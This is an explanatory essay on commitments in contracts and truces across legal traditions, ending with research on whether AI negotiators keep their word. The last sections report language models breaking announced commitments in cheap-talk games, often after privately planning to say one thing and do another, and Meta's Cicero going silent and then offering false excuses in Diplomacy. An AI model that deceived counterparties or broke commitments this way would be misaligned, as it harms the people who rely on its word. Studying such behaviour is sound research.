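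With a 50% chance of verification, a bonus of 20 for working has an expected value of 10 to the supplier, and a fine of 20 for shirking has an expected cost of 10. A supplier that cared only about money would work equally hard under either contract. In Canada and South Korea, suppliers who had accepted a contract behaved almost identically under the two. In China, they worked harder and shirked less under bonus contracts. Suppliers in all three countries accepted bonus contracts more readily than fine contracts.

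Canada scores 80 on Hofstede's scale of individualism, China 20 and South Korea 18. The two "collectivist" countries have nearly the same score, but on this question South Korea resembled Canada. A negotiator that had tested only Canada and China would probably have attributed the difference to a divide between East and West, and would then have been wrong about South Korea.

### Good faith before there is a contract

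The law can hold parties to more than their agreement says. In the United States, the commercial code lets courts use the customs of a trade and the parties' past dealings to interpret and supplement a sales contract, though clear written terms prevail if they conflict with either. It is a separate question whose understanding should prevail when the parties' customs differ.

Countries disagree more sharply about what negotiators owe each other before they sign. In the English case of *Walford v Miles* (1992), the owners of a photographic processing business were negotiating to sell it to the Walfords for £2 million. They promised to stop talking to other buyers if the Walfords' bank confirmed by letter that the money was available. The Walfords provided the letter, but the owners sold to someone else. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that an agreement to negotiate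 in good faith has no legal force, because each side may pursue its own interest and walk away. The promise to stop talking to other buyers was also unenforceable, because it had no time limit. The Walfords kept £700 in damages for misrepresentation.

German law imposes duties on parties once they start negotiating. A party that leads the other to count on a contract and then withdraws without good reason may have to pay for the expenses it caused. The French Civil Code requires good faith in negotiations and does not let the parties agree otherwise. Neither system normally awards the profit the deal would have brought, so the Walfords might not have recovered much more under either one. But an AI agent that keeps a supplier talking only to get a lower price from a rival supplier takes a legal risk in those countries that it may not take in England.

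English law has changed a little since 1992. Judges have read a duty of good faith into the *performance* of some long-term contracts, which they call "relational", as scholars do.

### When circumstances change

English law will rarely help a supplier who has agreed to a fixed price if the price of steel then triples. In *Davis Contractors v Fareham* (1956), a builder had agreed to put up 78 houses in eight months. A labour shortage stretched the work to 22 months and raised the cost, but the House of Lords held the builder to the price. Hardship would not release the builder unless events had made the job fundamentally different from the one in the contract.

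A German court can adjust a contract if its basis has changed so seriously that the parties would not have agreed to it on those terms, and it would be unreasonable to hold one of them to it. French courts refused for well over a century to revise private contracts in this way. Since October 2016, the French Civil Code has allowed a party to ask for renegotiation if an unforeseeable change makes performance excessively expensive and that party had not accepted the risk. The party must keep performing during the talks, and if they fail, a judge can revise or end the contract. This change in the law makes it harder to attribute the old rule to French national character.

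People judge a breach of contract partly by why it happened. In *Moral Judgment and Moral Heuristics in Breach of Contract*, Wilkinson-Ryan (2009) used online questionnaires to ask people about contractors who broke their agreements. Respondents wanted harsher penalties when the contractor broke the agreement to earn more than when the contractor was avoiding a loss. They were also more lenient when they set damages before the breach was definite. A supplier that can no longer afford the steel it promised is therefore likely to be treated more leniently if it calls before the delivery date and explains the loss it faces.

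The parties can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing down what happens if the price of steel triples, but AI negotiators seem to need prompting to do so. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026), language models negotiated a catering supply contract in a simulated market with changing prices, spoiled food and lost deliveries. The models left out clauses for these events unless the researchers prompted them to include some. In one very uncertain market, only three of nine pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides. Macaulay's businessmen also left out such clauses, but they could rely on the customs of their trade and knew whom to call when problems arose.

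## What makes a truce binding, and when does it lapse?

Unlike a buyer and a supplier, two armies in a truce usually cannot go to court when they disagree about an unwritten term. Each army has to judge for itself whether the other has broken the truce, often within hours and on the word of frightened soldiers, and a wrong judgement can restart the war.

A truce is a set of commitments not to attack. To know what it requires, the parties need to know whom it binds, how long it lasts, what conditions it depends on, what counts as a violation, how much notice a side must give before fighting again, and who can speak for the fighters. Three traditions have worked out answers:

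- The Hague Regulations of 1907 cover armistices between states at war. The University of Minnesota Human Rights Library carries their text. The entry for the parent treaty, lagen.nu's *Hague Convention (IV) on War on Land and its Annexed Regulations, 1907* (1907), lists 86 parties, and the rules bind other states as customary law.
- A hudna is a truce in Islamic law. Classical jurists derived its rules from the Quran and from the Prophet Muhammad's own agreements, mainly for dealings with non-Muslim powers.
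- A besa is a pledge in Albanian customary law. openDemocracy's *Besa* gives the usual translations as "faith", "trust" and "oath of peace". In a blood feud, it suspends revenge for a fixed time.

| | Hague Regulations | Hudna | Besa in a feud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Both states everywhere, or certain forces within a fixed area | Both communities, and any allies who join | The victim's family, towards the killer's |
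| How long | The agreed term, or until one side gives warning | Jurists disagree: four months, ten years, or whatever the ruler decides | Typically 24 hours, then 30 days |
| Conditions | Whatever the parties write | Whatever they write, if Islamic law allows it and Muslims benefit | Whatever the victim's family accepts |
| What ends it early | A serious violation by the other side | A violation by the other side or its allies and, for some jurists, a change in Muslim interests | Bloodshed during the pledge |
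| Notice | As agreed, but none in an urgent case after a serious violation | Required before a ruler renounces it | None, since everyone knows the last day |
| Who can speak | An authorised envoy under a white flag | The ruler or his deputy and, for some jurists, other Muslims | The victim's family, usually through mediators |

### A truce for a funeral

The besa is the simplest of the three. *Blood Feud in "Leke Dukagjini Code"*, by Çitaku, Çeku and Emini, describes the customary law of northern Albania and Kosovo, passed on by word of mouth until a priest, Shtjefën Gjeçovi, wrote it down in the early twentieth century. Under it, a family may avenge a killing by taking one life. If the family takes more than one, it owes blood in turn.

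In Gjeçovi's version, mediators can ask the victim's family for a besa of 24 hours, during which the killer attends the funeral of the man he killed. The village can then ask for another 30 days. The killer and his relatives can move about safely in that time, but afterwards the family may hunt him again. This deceives no one, because the family promised only a delay, not forgiveness. A commitment can therefore be sincere even if the promisor intends to resume fighting when it ends.

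Gjeçovi's text is only one record of what Albanians did. Other regions had other codes, and highlanders varied the rules as they passed them on. The Hungarian scholar Franz Nopcsa warned that the text reflected what the northern clergy wanted. Albania and Kosovo now punish feud killings as murder.

### Whose shot breaks a truce?

Under Article 40 of the Hague Regulations, a serious violation by one side allows the other to denounce the armistice and, in urgent cases, to resume fighting immediately. If private persons break the terms on their own initiative, Article 41 allows the injured side only to demand that the other side punish them or, if necessary, pay for the losses. For example, if a farmer decides on his own to shoot at a patrol, the armistice remains in force, but the patrol's side can demand that his government punish him.

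The articles do not define "serious", and they do not cover the common case of a soldier who fires against orders. He is not a private person, but his government has not decided to break its word. Article 38 requires official and timely notice of an armistice to the troops as well as to the authorities, because news travels slowly along a front and a unit that has not heard of the armistice will go on fighting.

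In a blood feud, almost no one in either family is seen as acting only for themselves. Çitaku and colleagues report that vengeance came to involve male first and second cousins. If a distant cousin fires during a besa, the other side may treat his shot as the whole family's, so whoever grants the besa has to be able to restrain the cousins.

The rules on who can speak for the fighters are similar in Islamic law, though more disputed. *The Concept of Treaty in Islamic Jurisprudence* (Bsoul, 2010) reports that most jurists allow only the ruler or his deputy to make a truce with another community. Jurists of the Hanafi school, one of the four main schools of Sunni law, also allow an ordinary Muslim to make one if it serves Muslim interests. Even the stricter jurists protect outsiders who entered Muslim territory relying on an unauthorised truce. These outsiders cannot stay, but the Muslims owe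 them a safe way out.

The Hanafis went further for safe conduct, a promise not to harm someone. If a Muslim on the battlefield made a gesture that enemies took for an offer of safety, it protected them, whatever he had meant by it. This differs from Searle's analysis, in which a promise depends on what the speaker intends. The rule makes sense on a battlefield, because an enemy who has put down his weapon after misreading a gesture can't pick it up again in time.

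### Hudaybiyya and how it ended

The most influential hudna is the one Muhammad made in 628 with the Quraysh, the tribe that ruled Mecca, at Hudaybiyya outside the city. Dawood's *In Diplomatic Banquet of Treaty* reproduces the text. Both sides agreed not to fight for ten years. The Muslims, who had come as pilgrims, would go home and return the next year for three nights, carrying only sheathed swords. Muhammad would send back anyone who came to him from the Quraysh without a guardian's permission, but the Quraysh would not send back anyone who left him.

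Muhammad kept to these terms even before the signing was complete. The Quraysh negotiator's son, a convert whom his father had locked up, escaped to the Muslim camp, and Muhammad handed him back. The Quraysh later found the clause on returning people so inconvenient that they asked to drop it, and Muhammad agreed.

Another clause let other tribes join either side. The Khuza'a joined Muhammad, and the Banu Bakr joined the Quraysh. This extended the peace to two more tribes, but any quarrel between them could now end it. Less than two years later, according to Middle East Eye's *Israel-Palestine war*, the Quraysh side broke the truce by unlawfully killing members of a tribe allied with Muhammad. In the traditional account, men of the Banu Bakr attacked the Khuza'a with help from some of the Quraysh. Abu Sufyan, a Quraysh leader, went to Medina to save the truce but failed. Muhammad marched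 on Mecca in January 630 and took it almost without a fight.

Defenders of the hudna say Muhammad kept the truce until the other side broke it. Critics say he had become much stronger since 628 and could have accepted compensation for the dead. They may both be right. The alliance clause made the attack a breach, which let Muhammad choose whether to end the truce, and by then he was strong enough to do so. The surviving accounts come from Muslim writers, the earliest of whom wrote more than a century later, and the Quraysh left no account.

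### Ten years, four months or no fixed term

Many modern works give ten years as the longest truce that Islamic law permits, based on the truce of Hudaybiyya. Mourad (2026), in *1340–1345*, calls this ill-informed, and the range of opinions in Bsoul's survey supports him. Shafi'i jurists allowed a strong ruler four months and a weak one a renewable ten years. Hanafis let the ruler set the length according to Muslim interests. Malikis also left the length to the ruler but suggested no more than four months unless Muslims were unable to fight. The Hanbali jurist Ibn Qudama compared a truce to a lease, with a limit of ten years and any number of renewals.

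In practice, rulers agreed to much longer truces. Mourad mentions treaties of 20, 25 and 30 years between Muslim rulers in North Africa or Iberia and European powers. In 1397 the ruler of Tunis made a treaty with Pisa "in perpetuity".

Ibn Qayyim al-Jawziyya, a Hanbali scholar in Damascus, defended truces with no fixed term in a book he wrote between 1340 and 1345. His opponents argued that God commands people to fulfil their contracts, so a truce without an end date would bind Muslims for ever, and only God could impose such an obligation. Ibn Qayyim replied that such a truce could work like a business partnership, which lasts until one partner withdraws. Either side could cancel it at any time, provided they told the other side and did not betray them. He thought an open-ended truce was often wiser than a long fixed one, because Muslims might benefit from fighting before the fixed term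 was over.

Ibn Qayyim cited as precedent Muhammad's agreement with the Jews of the oasis of Khaybar, whom Muhammad allowed to stay "as long as we wish". He claimed that nearly all of Muhammad's treaties with polytheists had been similarly open-ended. Mourad objects that this treats a single case as the rule and ignores Hudaybiyya, which had a ten-year term. Ibn Qayyim also misreported some of the earlier jurists he cited. But his argument from the nature of contracts does not depend on these precedents and seems stronger than his historical argument.

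Mourad translates the Arabic term *al-hudna al-mutlaqa* as "permanent truce", which could mislead a negotiator. Such a truce gives the other side less security than a binding ten-year truce, since either party can end it as soon as next month. It closely resembles an armistice with no set duration under Article 36 of the Hague Regulations, which lets either side resume fighting at any time, provided it gives the agreed warning.

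A warning that a truce is ending is useful only if it arrives in time. According to Dawood, jurists required a ruler who renounced a treaty to inform the other side and then wait until its central government could reasonably be expected to know. In the ninth chapter of the Quran, Muslims give four months' notice to polytheists who had broken their treaties, while polytheists who had kept theirs remain protected.

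### Is a hudna only a pause to rearm?

Some commentators claim that a Muslim group offering a hudna is only buying time until it is strong enough to attack. They can cite classical texts:

- The Quran tells Muslims not to ask for peace while they have the upper hand (47:35). Many jurists accepted a truce mainly when Muslims were weak or had some other need for it.
- The tenth-century Hanafi jurist al-Jassas thought that the Quran encourages truces in times of weakness and assumes that fighting will resume once Muslims are strong.
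- Several jurists ruled that a permanent treaty becomes void as soon as Muslims are able to fight. Hanafis also let a ruler end a truce that no longer served Muslim interests, after giving notice.

Those who regard a hudna as binding have texts too:

- The Quran commands believers to fulfil their obligations (5:1) and to respect a treaty with polytheists who have kept it until its term ends (9:4).
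- Shaybani, an eighth-century Hanafi authority on relations between states, held that a truce could be permanent and that Muslims could not annul it because they had regained the ability to fight. He also treated an attack during a truce as perfidy, which Islam forbids.
- Two modern scholars, Wahba al-Zuhayli and Muhammad Abu Zahra, reject the Hanafi rule on early termination because it conflicts with the duty to keep agreements.

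Much of the first list concerns when a ruler may *make* a truce, and weakness is a common reason for making one in any tradition. Rearming during a truce does not violate it unless the terms forbid it, and the other side can rearm as well. Jurists disagree more seriously over whether a ruler may end a fixed-term truce early because circumstances have changed. Some respected jurists allowed this, so a negotiator cannot assume that the word "hudna" guarantees the full term. But they required notice, and none of these texts permits a surprise attack on a party that has kept its side. Bsoul even reads Ibn Qayyim as forbidding Muslims to fight unless the other side breaks the truce first. The passage Mourad translates is less strict, since it allows either side to cancel an open-ended truce after giving notice.

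The texts also cannot show what a particular group will do. Leaders of Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, have offered Israel a long hudna several times since the early 1990s. A sympathetic opinion piece in Middle East Eye describes the terms as an Israeli withdrawal to the 1967 borders and the release of all Palestinian prisoners, without recognition of Israel. Hamas has not explained what would happen when the truce ended. The piece compares Hamas's position to that of the IRA, which stopped fighting without giving up its hope of a united Ireland. Sceptics reply that the hudna would only be a prelude to destroying Israel.

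The sceptics can make their case without a theory about Islamic law, because their best evidence is what Hamas has said and done about Israel, including its attack of 7 October 2023. But an AI negotiator that discounted every hudna because of Hamas would make the same mistake as a lender who discounts every promise from West Africa. The negotiator should check whether the truce has a fixed term, whether either side can cancel early and with how much notice, and whether this particular group kept its previous truces.

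### Tahdiya, a calm that one side declares

Palestinian factions have also used a looser word, *tahdiya*, which means "calming". Middle East Eye describes three *tahdiyas* that Hamas and other factions declared unilaterally, in 2002, 2003 and 2005. The first collapsed within weeks, when Israel killed the Hamas leader Salah Shehadeh. The third was meant to last until the end of 2005 but continued well beyond that.

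The second truce, declared by Palestinian factions, began on 29 June 2003. On 8 August, Israeli forces raided a refugee camp to arrest Hamas members and killed four Palestinians. On 19 August, a suicide bomber killed about 20 Israelis on a bus in Jerusalem, and two days later Israel killed another Hamas leader, Ismail Abu Shanab. Palestinians could say that Israel's raid had wrecked the calm, while Israel could say that it had never agreed to stop arresting people. The truce was conditional, meaning that the factions had to keep it only while certain conditions held. Israel had not accepted the conditions they set for it, so the two sides had no common standard for judging a violation.

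A unilateral truce can still be useful because it lets enemies who refuse to talk to each other test whether restraint by one side brings restraint by the other. A mediator who relays one should report what the declaring side will do and under what conditions. Reporting that "both sides have agreed to a calm" would credit the other side with a promise it hasn't made.

### One halt with several names

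In February 2016 the United States and Russia arranged a halt to much of the fighting in Syria, and they chose its name carefully. *What's in a Word?* (Lund, 2016) explains that diplomats had been working towards a "ceasefire". The Syrian opposition had declared that a ceasefire could happen only once a transitional government was forming, because it expected President Bashar al-Assad to concede nothing after the military pressure stopped. If the two powers had imposed something called a ceasefire, the opposition's alliance would probably have broken up.

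They called it a "cessation of hostilities" instead. John Kerry, the American secretary of state, described it as "a pause that is dependent on the process going forward". In Arabic, American officials said *hudna* rather than *waqf itlaq al-nar*, the literal equivalent of "ceasefire". One diplomat told Lund that the word made clear that the opposition had not given up any of its demands. Some Israelis distrust a hudna because the word implies something temporary, but that same meaning made a halt acceptable to Syrians. An AI translator that rendered *hudna* as "ceasefire" would have restored the term the negotiators had avoided.

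The name worked as constructive ambiguity, since journalists could keep writing "ceasefire" while the opposition denied having agreed to one. But the name did not settle what the halt required. Each side accused the other of violations almost at once, and most of the arrangement had collapsed by the summer.

India and Pakistan disagreed in a similar way after four days of strikes in May 2025. Pakistan and President Trump announced a ceasefire. Indian officials spoke of an understanding between the two armies to stop firing, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India had only paused its operations. The firing mostly stopped despite the disagreement. But a government that has "paused" its operations can resume them without admitting to breaking a promise, so the wording would matter most after another attack.

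Making a halt depend on continuing talks, as Kerry did, creates another difficulty, because either side can stop talking. The first phase of the Gaza ceasefire that began on 19 January 2025 was to last 42 days, and longer if the parties were still negotiating the second phase. Those negotiations hardly started. Hamas accused Israel of avoiding them, and Israel accused Hamas of rejecting American proposals to prolong the first phase. On 18 March Israel resumed large-scale bombing, which killed more than 400 people that day, according to Gaza's health ministry. A clause stating what counted as negotiating, and who would decide that talks had failed, might not have prevented the bombing, but it would have made it easier to tell who had let the truce lapse.

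### How many incidents can a truce survive?

Even if both sides want a truce to last, accidents can destroy it. Suppose that each day carries a 5% chance that an accident happens and one side reads it as a violation, and that the days are independent. If the truce ends at the first such incident, the chance that it survives 30 days is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%

If the parties tolerate one incident and end the truce only at the second, we add the chance of exactly one incident in 30 days:

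0.95³⁰ + 30 × 0.05 × 0.95²⁹ ≈ 21% + 34% = 55%

The parties could do equally well by preventing misreadings. If a telephone line between the commanders cleared up three out of five accidents, the daily risk would fall to 2%, and a truce that tolerated no incidents would also have a 55% chance of surviving. With both the line and tolerance of one incident, the chance would rise to 88%.

Real incidents are not independent, since one shooting makes everyone nervous and the next more likely. Also, a commander who knows that the enemy will overlook one attack may plan one. Article 41 suggests a way to limit this problem by making tolerance depend on what the other side does next. A government that investigates, punishes the culprit and pays for the damage gives some evidence that it did not order the attack. Doing nothing is evidence that it did, or that it cannot control its own fighters.

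On the fifth day of a second truce in Syria, in September 2016, aircraft of the American-led coalition bombed Syrian soldiers, killing at least 60. The United States said it had mistaken them for Islamic State fighters. Two days later the Syrian army, which had called the truce a "regime of calm" (*tahdiya*), declared it over and blamed rebel violations. The truce might have failed anyway, but the bombing made it much harder to defend.

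The Gaza ceasefire of October 2025 survived two rounds of deadly violence in its first month. On its tenth day, an attack in Rafah killed two Israeli soldiers. Hamas said that it had lost contact with its fighters there months earlier. Israel bombed targets across Gaza, killing dozens of people, and then announced that it was observing the ceasefire again. Nine days later another soldier died, Israeli strikes killed about 100 people, and the ceasefire resumed the next morning. By tolerating such episodes, the parties avoided a return to full-scale war. But if a truce can survive a night in which about 100 people are killed, its survival is weak evidence that people are safe. An AI system that monitors a truce should therefore report casualties as well as whether the agreement is still in force.

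### Which terms make truces last?

In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna studied how long peace lasted after ceasefires in wars between states since 1946. Peace lasted longer after stronger agreements. Four kinds of provision appeared to help: demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, explicit guarantees by outside powers, and joint commissions where the two sides could settle disputes.

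Fortna argues that such terms make an attack less worthwhile, give each side better information about what the other intends, and keep accidents from escalating. A demilitarised zone helps in all three ways. An attacking army must cross it first, which takes time and reveals the plan, and sentries on either side are too far apart to shoot at each other by mistake. Like the telephone line in the example, a joint commission gives officers somewhere to take a complaint before they retaliate.

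Enemies who already want peace may be more willing to accept strong terms, so the terms might reflect good intentions and have no effect of their own. Fortna tried to address this by accounting for other influences on peace, such as how decisively the war ended, how many people it killed and how the two sides compared in strength. Peace still lasted longer after strong agreements. But nobody can fully measure how much two governments want peace, so her results may overstate the effect of the terms.

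They may also apply less well to civil wars, which produce most of today's truces. *Introducing the Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2023) counted 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020, or about 20 per conflict. Most cannot have ended the war, and many were never meant to. A three-day halt for vaccinations succeeds if the shooting stops for three days, so researchers who count every resumption of fighting as a failure will underrate short truces. For the same reason, a mediator should not dismiss a group's offer only because fighting resumed after its previous truce. It matters whether the group broke that truce early or kept it until the agreed date.

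An AI mediator usually cannot supply peacekeepers or a guarantee from a great power, but it can propose a joint commission and ask the parties to write down what counts as a serious violation, how long each side has to investigate an incident, and when a warning takes effect. Shaybani gave similar advice more than 1,200 years ago. Dawood quotes him as observing that Muslims may take some things for granted that other nations do not, so a treaty must state them expressly.

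## Do AI negotiators keep their word?

Even a clearly written truce or contract will fail if the parties' agents abandon it as soon as they find a better option. Researchers have mostly used simple games to test whether language models do this, because in a game they can calculate exactly what an agent gains by breaking a promise and who loses as a result.

### When is cheap talk worth believing?

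In these games a promise is cheap talk, meaning a message that does not bind the sender and whose sending does not itself change the sender's payoff. Game theorists hold that a listener still has good reason to believe a promise if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it.

Suppose five people work on a project and each chooses an effort from 0 to 5. Each earns $3 per unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus $2 per unit of their own effort. If all five announce 5 and believe each other, each earns $5 by keeping their word. Anyone who drops to 4 earns only $4, so nobody has a reason to break the promise.

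Suppose five diners agree to split the bill. A cheap dish costs $2 and gives $5 worth of enjoyment, while an expensive one costs $8 and gives $10 worth. Each diner comes out $3 ahead if everyone orders the cheap dish, but only $2 ahead if everyone orders the expensive one. Whatever the others order, a diner who switches to the expensive dish gains $5 of enjoyment and pays only $1.20 more. A selfish diner would therefore want the others to believe "I'll order the cheap dish", but would then order the expensive one.

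### Six games and nine models

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on these two games and four others. The models were released between late 2024 and late 2025 and included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In the other four games, players decide how many fish to take from a shared lake, how many tokens to put into a common pool, whether to make a sacrifice that only one player needs to make, and whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half the group goes.

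Each game had three, four or five players, but only one was a real model. The prompt gave the model its own public announcement and those of the other players, then asked what it would actually do. The researchers asked each question five times and used the most common answer.

They defined the incentive to deviate as

Γ = (the most the model could earn) − (what it would earn by keeping its announcement)

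where both amounts assume that the other players do what they announced. They sorted broken announcements into four kinds:

- A win-win deviation raises the model's payoff without harming the group.
- A selfish deviation raises the model's payoff and harms the group.
- An altruistic deviation helps the group without raising the model's payoff.
- A sabotaging deviation helps neither.

In one instance, three players share a lake and each may catch up to five fish. If they catch more than nine in total, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. The model has announced that it will catch two, and the others have announced four each.

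| Model's catch | Total | Lake | Model's payoff | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | survives | 0 | altruistic |
| 1 | 9 | survives | 1 | win-win |
| 2 | 10 | collapses | 0 | keeps its announcement |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 11 to 13 | collapses | 0 | changes nothing |

The model gains one fish by deviating. If it catches one fish instead of the promised two, it has broken its word, but the other two players get four fish each instead of none and would be unlikely to complain. Nobody wanted the model to catch two fish, so by Searle's conditions it is odd to call this a broken promise.

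### What does a rate of 56.6% mean?

On average, the models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B, a small Chinese model, to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Group size made almost no difference.

The number of scenarios in each game implies that every possible announcement came up equally often. A model that ignored its own announcement would contradict it half the time in the three games with two options and five times out of six in the three games with six options, for an average of 66.7%. GPT-5-mini contradicted its announcements at exactly that rate, GPT-5 at 63.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 56.6%. Most of the models, then, gave their announcements little weight but did not try to contradict them.

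Only Qwen3-30B was far below the baseline. Its contributions to the common pool always matched what it had announced, but this may be because it was bad at finding better moves, not because it was loyal. In the effort game, it also stuck to its announcements when departing from them would have earned it more and harmed nobody.

How often the models broke their word depended on who gained and who lost. When a win-win deviation was available, the models took one 72.9% of the time. They took selfish ones 38.4% of the time, altruistic ones 27.7% and sabotaging ones 19.3%. The selfish rate is the most relevant to a buyer or a supplier, because only selfish deviations benefit the model at other people's expense. That rate varied widely between models. GPT-5 broke its announcement in 83% of the common-pool scenarios, the same rate as a player that always keeps all its tokens, while DeepSeek-v3.2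 did so in 21% to 36%, depending on group size.

The win-win label can also understate the harm of breaking a promise, because it is assigned as if everyone else keeps their word. Suppose two of three players announce that they will volunteer. Each can gain $1 by dropping out if the other still volunteers, so dropping out counts as win-win. But if both drop out, all three players lose $5.

Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. They conclude that most of the reasoning included no stated awareness of breaking a promise. About 50% of it did not mention the model's announcement, and another 4% mentioned it without acknowledging any change. They reach a clear majority only by also counting neutral remarks such as "reconsidering". GPT-5-mini left out the announcement in 83% of its explanations, compared with 19% for Qwen3-235B.

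The prompt asked for brief reasoning, so a model might have left out something that affected its choice. Some explanations also did not match the recorded choice. In one published example, Qwen3-30B argued for keeping its promise to catch no fish, but it was recorded as catching five.

### Were these the models' promises?

The models may not have promised anything. The researchers chose every announcement and then told the model that the announcement was its own. They also prompted the models to maximise their payout, without saying that announcements were binding. A person with those instructions might well treat the announcement as a bluff. The online workers who mostly kept their promises had promised in their own words or by their own choice, and nobody had told them to earn as much as possible.

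Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same temptations. They add that a model willing to break an assigned commitment would probably break its own too. This does not follow, because someone can take their own promises seriously and still feel free to ignore one that a stranger attributes to them.

The experiment may still be relevant to commitments that an AI negotiator inherits. A sales manager might promise a customer early delivery and then hand the account to an AI agent. The agent would learn of the promise from a line of text, as these models did, and its principal would want it to take that line seriously.

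### When models make their own announcements

Three months later, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the main objection. It tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick on the same six games, but in groups of five real models that played ten rounds together. In each round, the models wrote private plans, took turns publicly announcing what they would do, and then made their choices in private. After seeing the results, they rated how much they trusted each other, and they could use those ratings in the next round.

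The table shows how often models broke their announcements when all five players were copies of the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a bill | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| Crowded bar | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Shared lake | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteering | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Common pool | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Lowest effort | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

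On average, models that wrote their own announcements still broke 48.6% of them. The drop from 56.6% cannot be attributed to self-written announcements, because the models, the number of rounds and the other players also changed. The differences between games are more informative, and a single honesty score for each model would hide them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were most reliable in the effort game, where a player who expects the others to keep their word gains nothing by breaking its own.

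For about four out of five broken announcements, the model had already written in its private plan that it would announce one thing and do another. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteering game, where it had planned only 4.5% of its broken announcements. The private plans make forgetfulness a less likely explanation for the results. But the planning prompt included separate questions about what the model intended to do and what it would say in public, which may have suggested that the answers could differ. The researchers also told every model to maximise its outcome.

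Some of the highest rates do not reflect broken promises in the ordinary sense. In the bill-splitting game, the Llama and GPT models have nearly the same score in the table, but only the GPT models let the other players down. The Llama models said they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They averaged $2.99 each, almost the most that players can earn if they all earn the same amount. The GPT models said they would order the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned $2 each.

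Repetition made some models more truthful without making them more cooperative. In the bill-splitting game, all the Claude models broke their announcements in the first round, but only 6% did in the second. Their earnings stayed at about $2 because they kept ordering the expensive dish. The main change was that they stopped denying it. This could still help a negotiator, since a buyer who knows that a supplier will not reserve parts can look elsewhere. In the common pool game, Claude's earnings rose from $5 to $6.07 as its announcements became more reliable, so honesty and cooperation improved together. GPT-5.2 became just as honest in that game, but it announced that it would contribute almost nothing and then did so.

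Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is the newest model in any of the experiments described here. AI companies have since released much more capable models. These may keep promises more often, but they may also be better at identifying when breaking one would benefit them, so the 2026 rates can't be used to predict how they will behave.

### When different models share a table

An AI buyer and an AI supplier will often run on models from different companies. Shi and colleagues found that this can make one side consistently worse off. When one Llama model split a bill with four GPT models, the Llama model averaged $0.82 a round and the GPT models averaged $2.37. With four Claude models, it averaged $0.02 and they averaged $2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

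Each time Llama ordered the cheap dish while the others ordered the expensive one, it lost $3.80 and each of the others gained $1.20. If the others always ordered the expensive dish, the payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with the GPT models and 52% with the Claude models.

The researchers think Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treated them as non-binding. Llama would then be like the foreigner who hears "I will come on Saturday" and waits at home. But Llama may have been more inclined to order cheaply, whatever anyone announced. Running the same groups without announcements would help separate these explanations. The pattern also did not hold in every group. When two Llama models were grouped with three GPT models, the Llama models earned more, $4.38 against $1.53.

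The gaps were also much smaller in several other games. A company can't assume that two models share a convention about announcements, but it also can't tell from one game which model will lose.

### Was Cicero honest?

Before these experiments, researchers had argued about AI players' promises mostly in the context of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Each turn, the players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time. No player can keep winning for long without help, but the rules don't require anyone to keep an agreement.

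In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a program that combined a language model with a planning program and played the board game Diplomacy at a human level. Its developers trained it to send messages that matched its plans, and described it as largely honest. Peter Park and other researchers disputed that description in a 2024 survey of AI deception. In one example, Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved there.

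The account of Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, partly supports both sides. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as saying that Cicero generally did not lie about what it was doing. When it had decided to attack a player, a filter rejected honest messages because they would have hurt its chances, so Cicero went silent. In the next turn, it often apologized to a player it had disappointed and said it had not seen the message in time. Zijlstra suspects that it picked up this excuse from human players, who often use it after a silence. The excuse worked well as long as Cicero did not use it on the same person twice.

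The two sides were partly judging different things. A sender can write a message that matches its current plan, then find a better plan and break the promise. Cicero's training addressed only whether a message matched the plan at the time of writing. It did not require Cicero to keep to an announced plan or to warn an ally when the plan changed. The excuse, which was not about a plan, was also false. A supplier's agent built the same way might sincerely promise parts for the 30th, sell them to someone else, and then stop answering the buyer's messages.

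Cicero's record is also weak evidence that deception wins games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech et al., 2025) cites a 2024 analysis which found that Cicero owed its success mainly to better strategy, not communication.

### Counting betrayals in Diplomacy

Duffy and colleagues built software that lets language models play Diplomacy without special training. They tracked the promises of four models from 2025, each playing France in eight games. Gemini-2.5-Flash broke the smallest share of its promises (35.2%), and Kimi-K2 broke the largest (51.2%).

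To produce these figures, one copy of GPT-4o picked out promises in France's messages, and another compared them with France's next orders. The first copy's instructions counted "Let's..." and "We should..." as possible promises. Many speakers use such phrases only to suggest an idea, so the method probably recorded some commitments that nobody had made. The researchers checked 50 messages by running GPT-4o with three different settings, and the answers agreed 84% of the time. This shows that GPT-4o's judgments were fairly consistent, but not that a human player would have agreed with them.

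A failed order could also count as a betrayal, because the second copy's instructions listed failing to provide promised support as a way of breaking a promise. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the orders that models wrote, usually because these general-purpose models had made a mistake. If a model tried to support an ally but wrote the order incorrectly, the judge would see only that no support had arrived.

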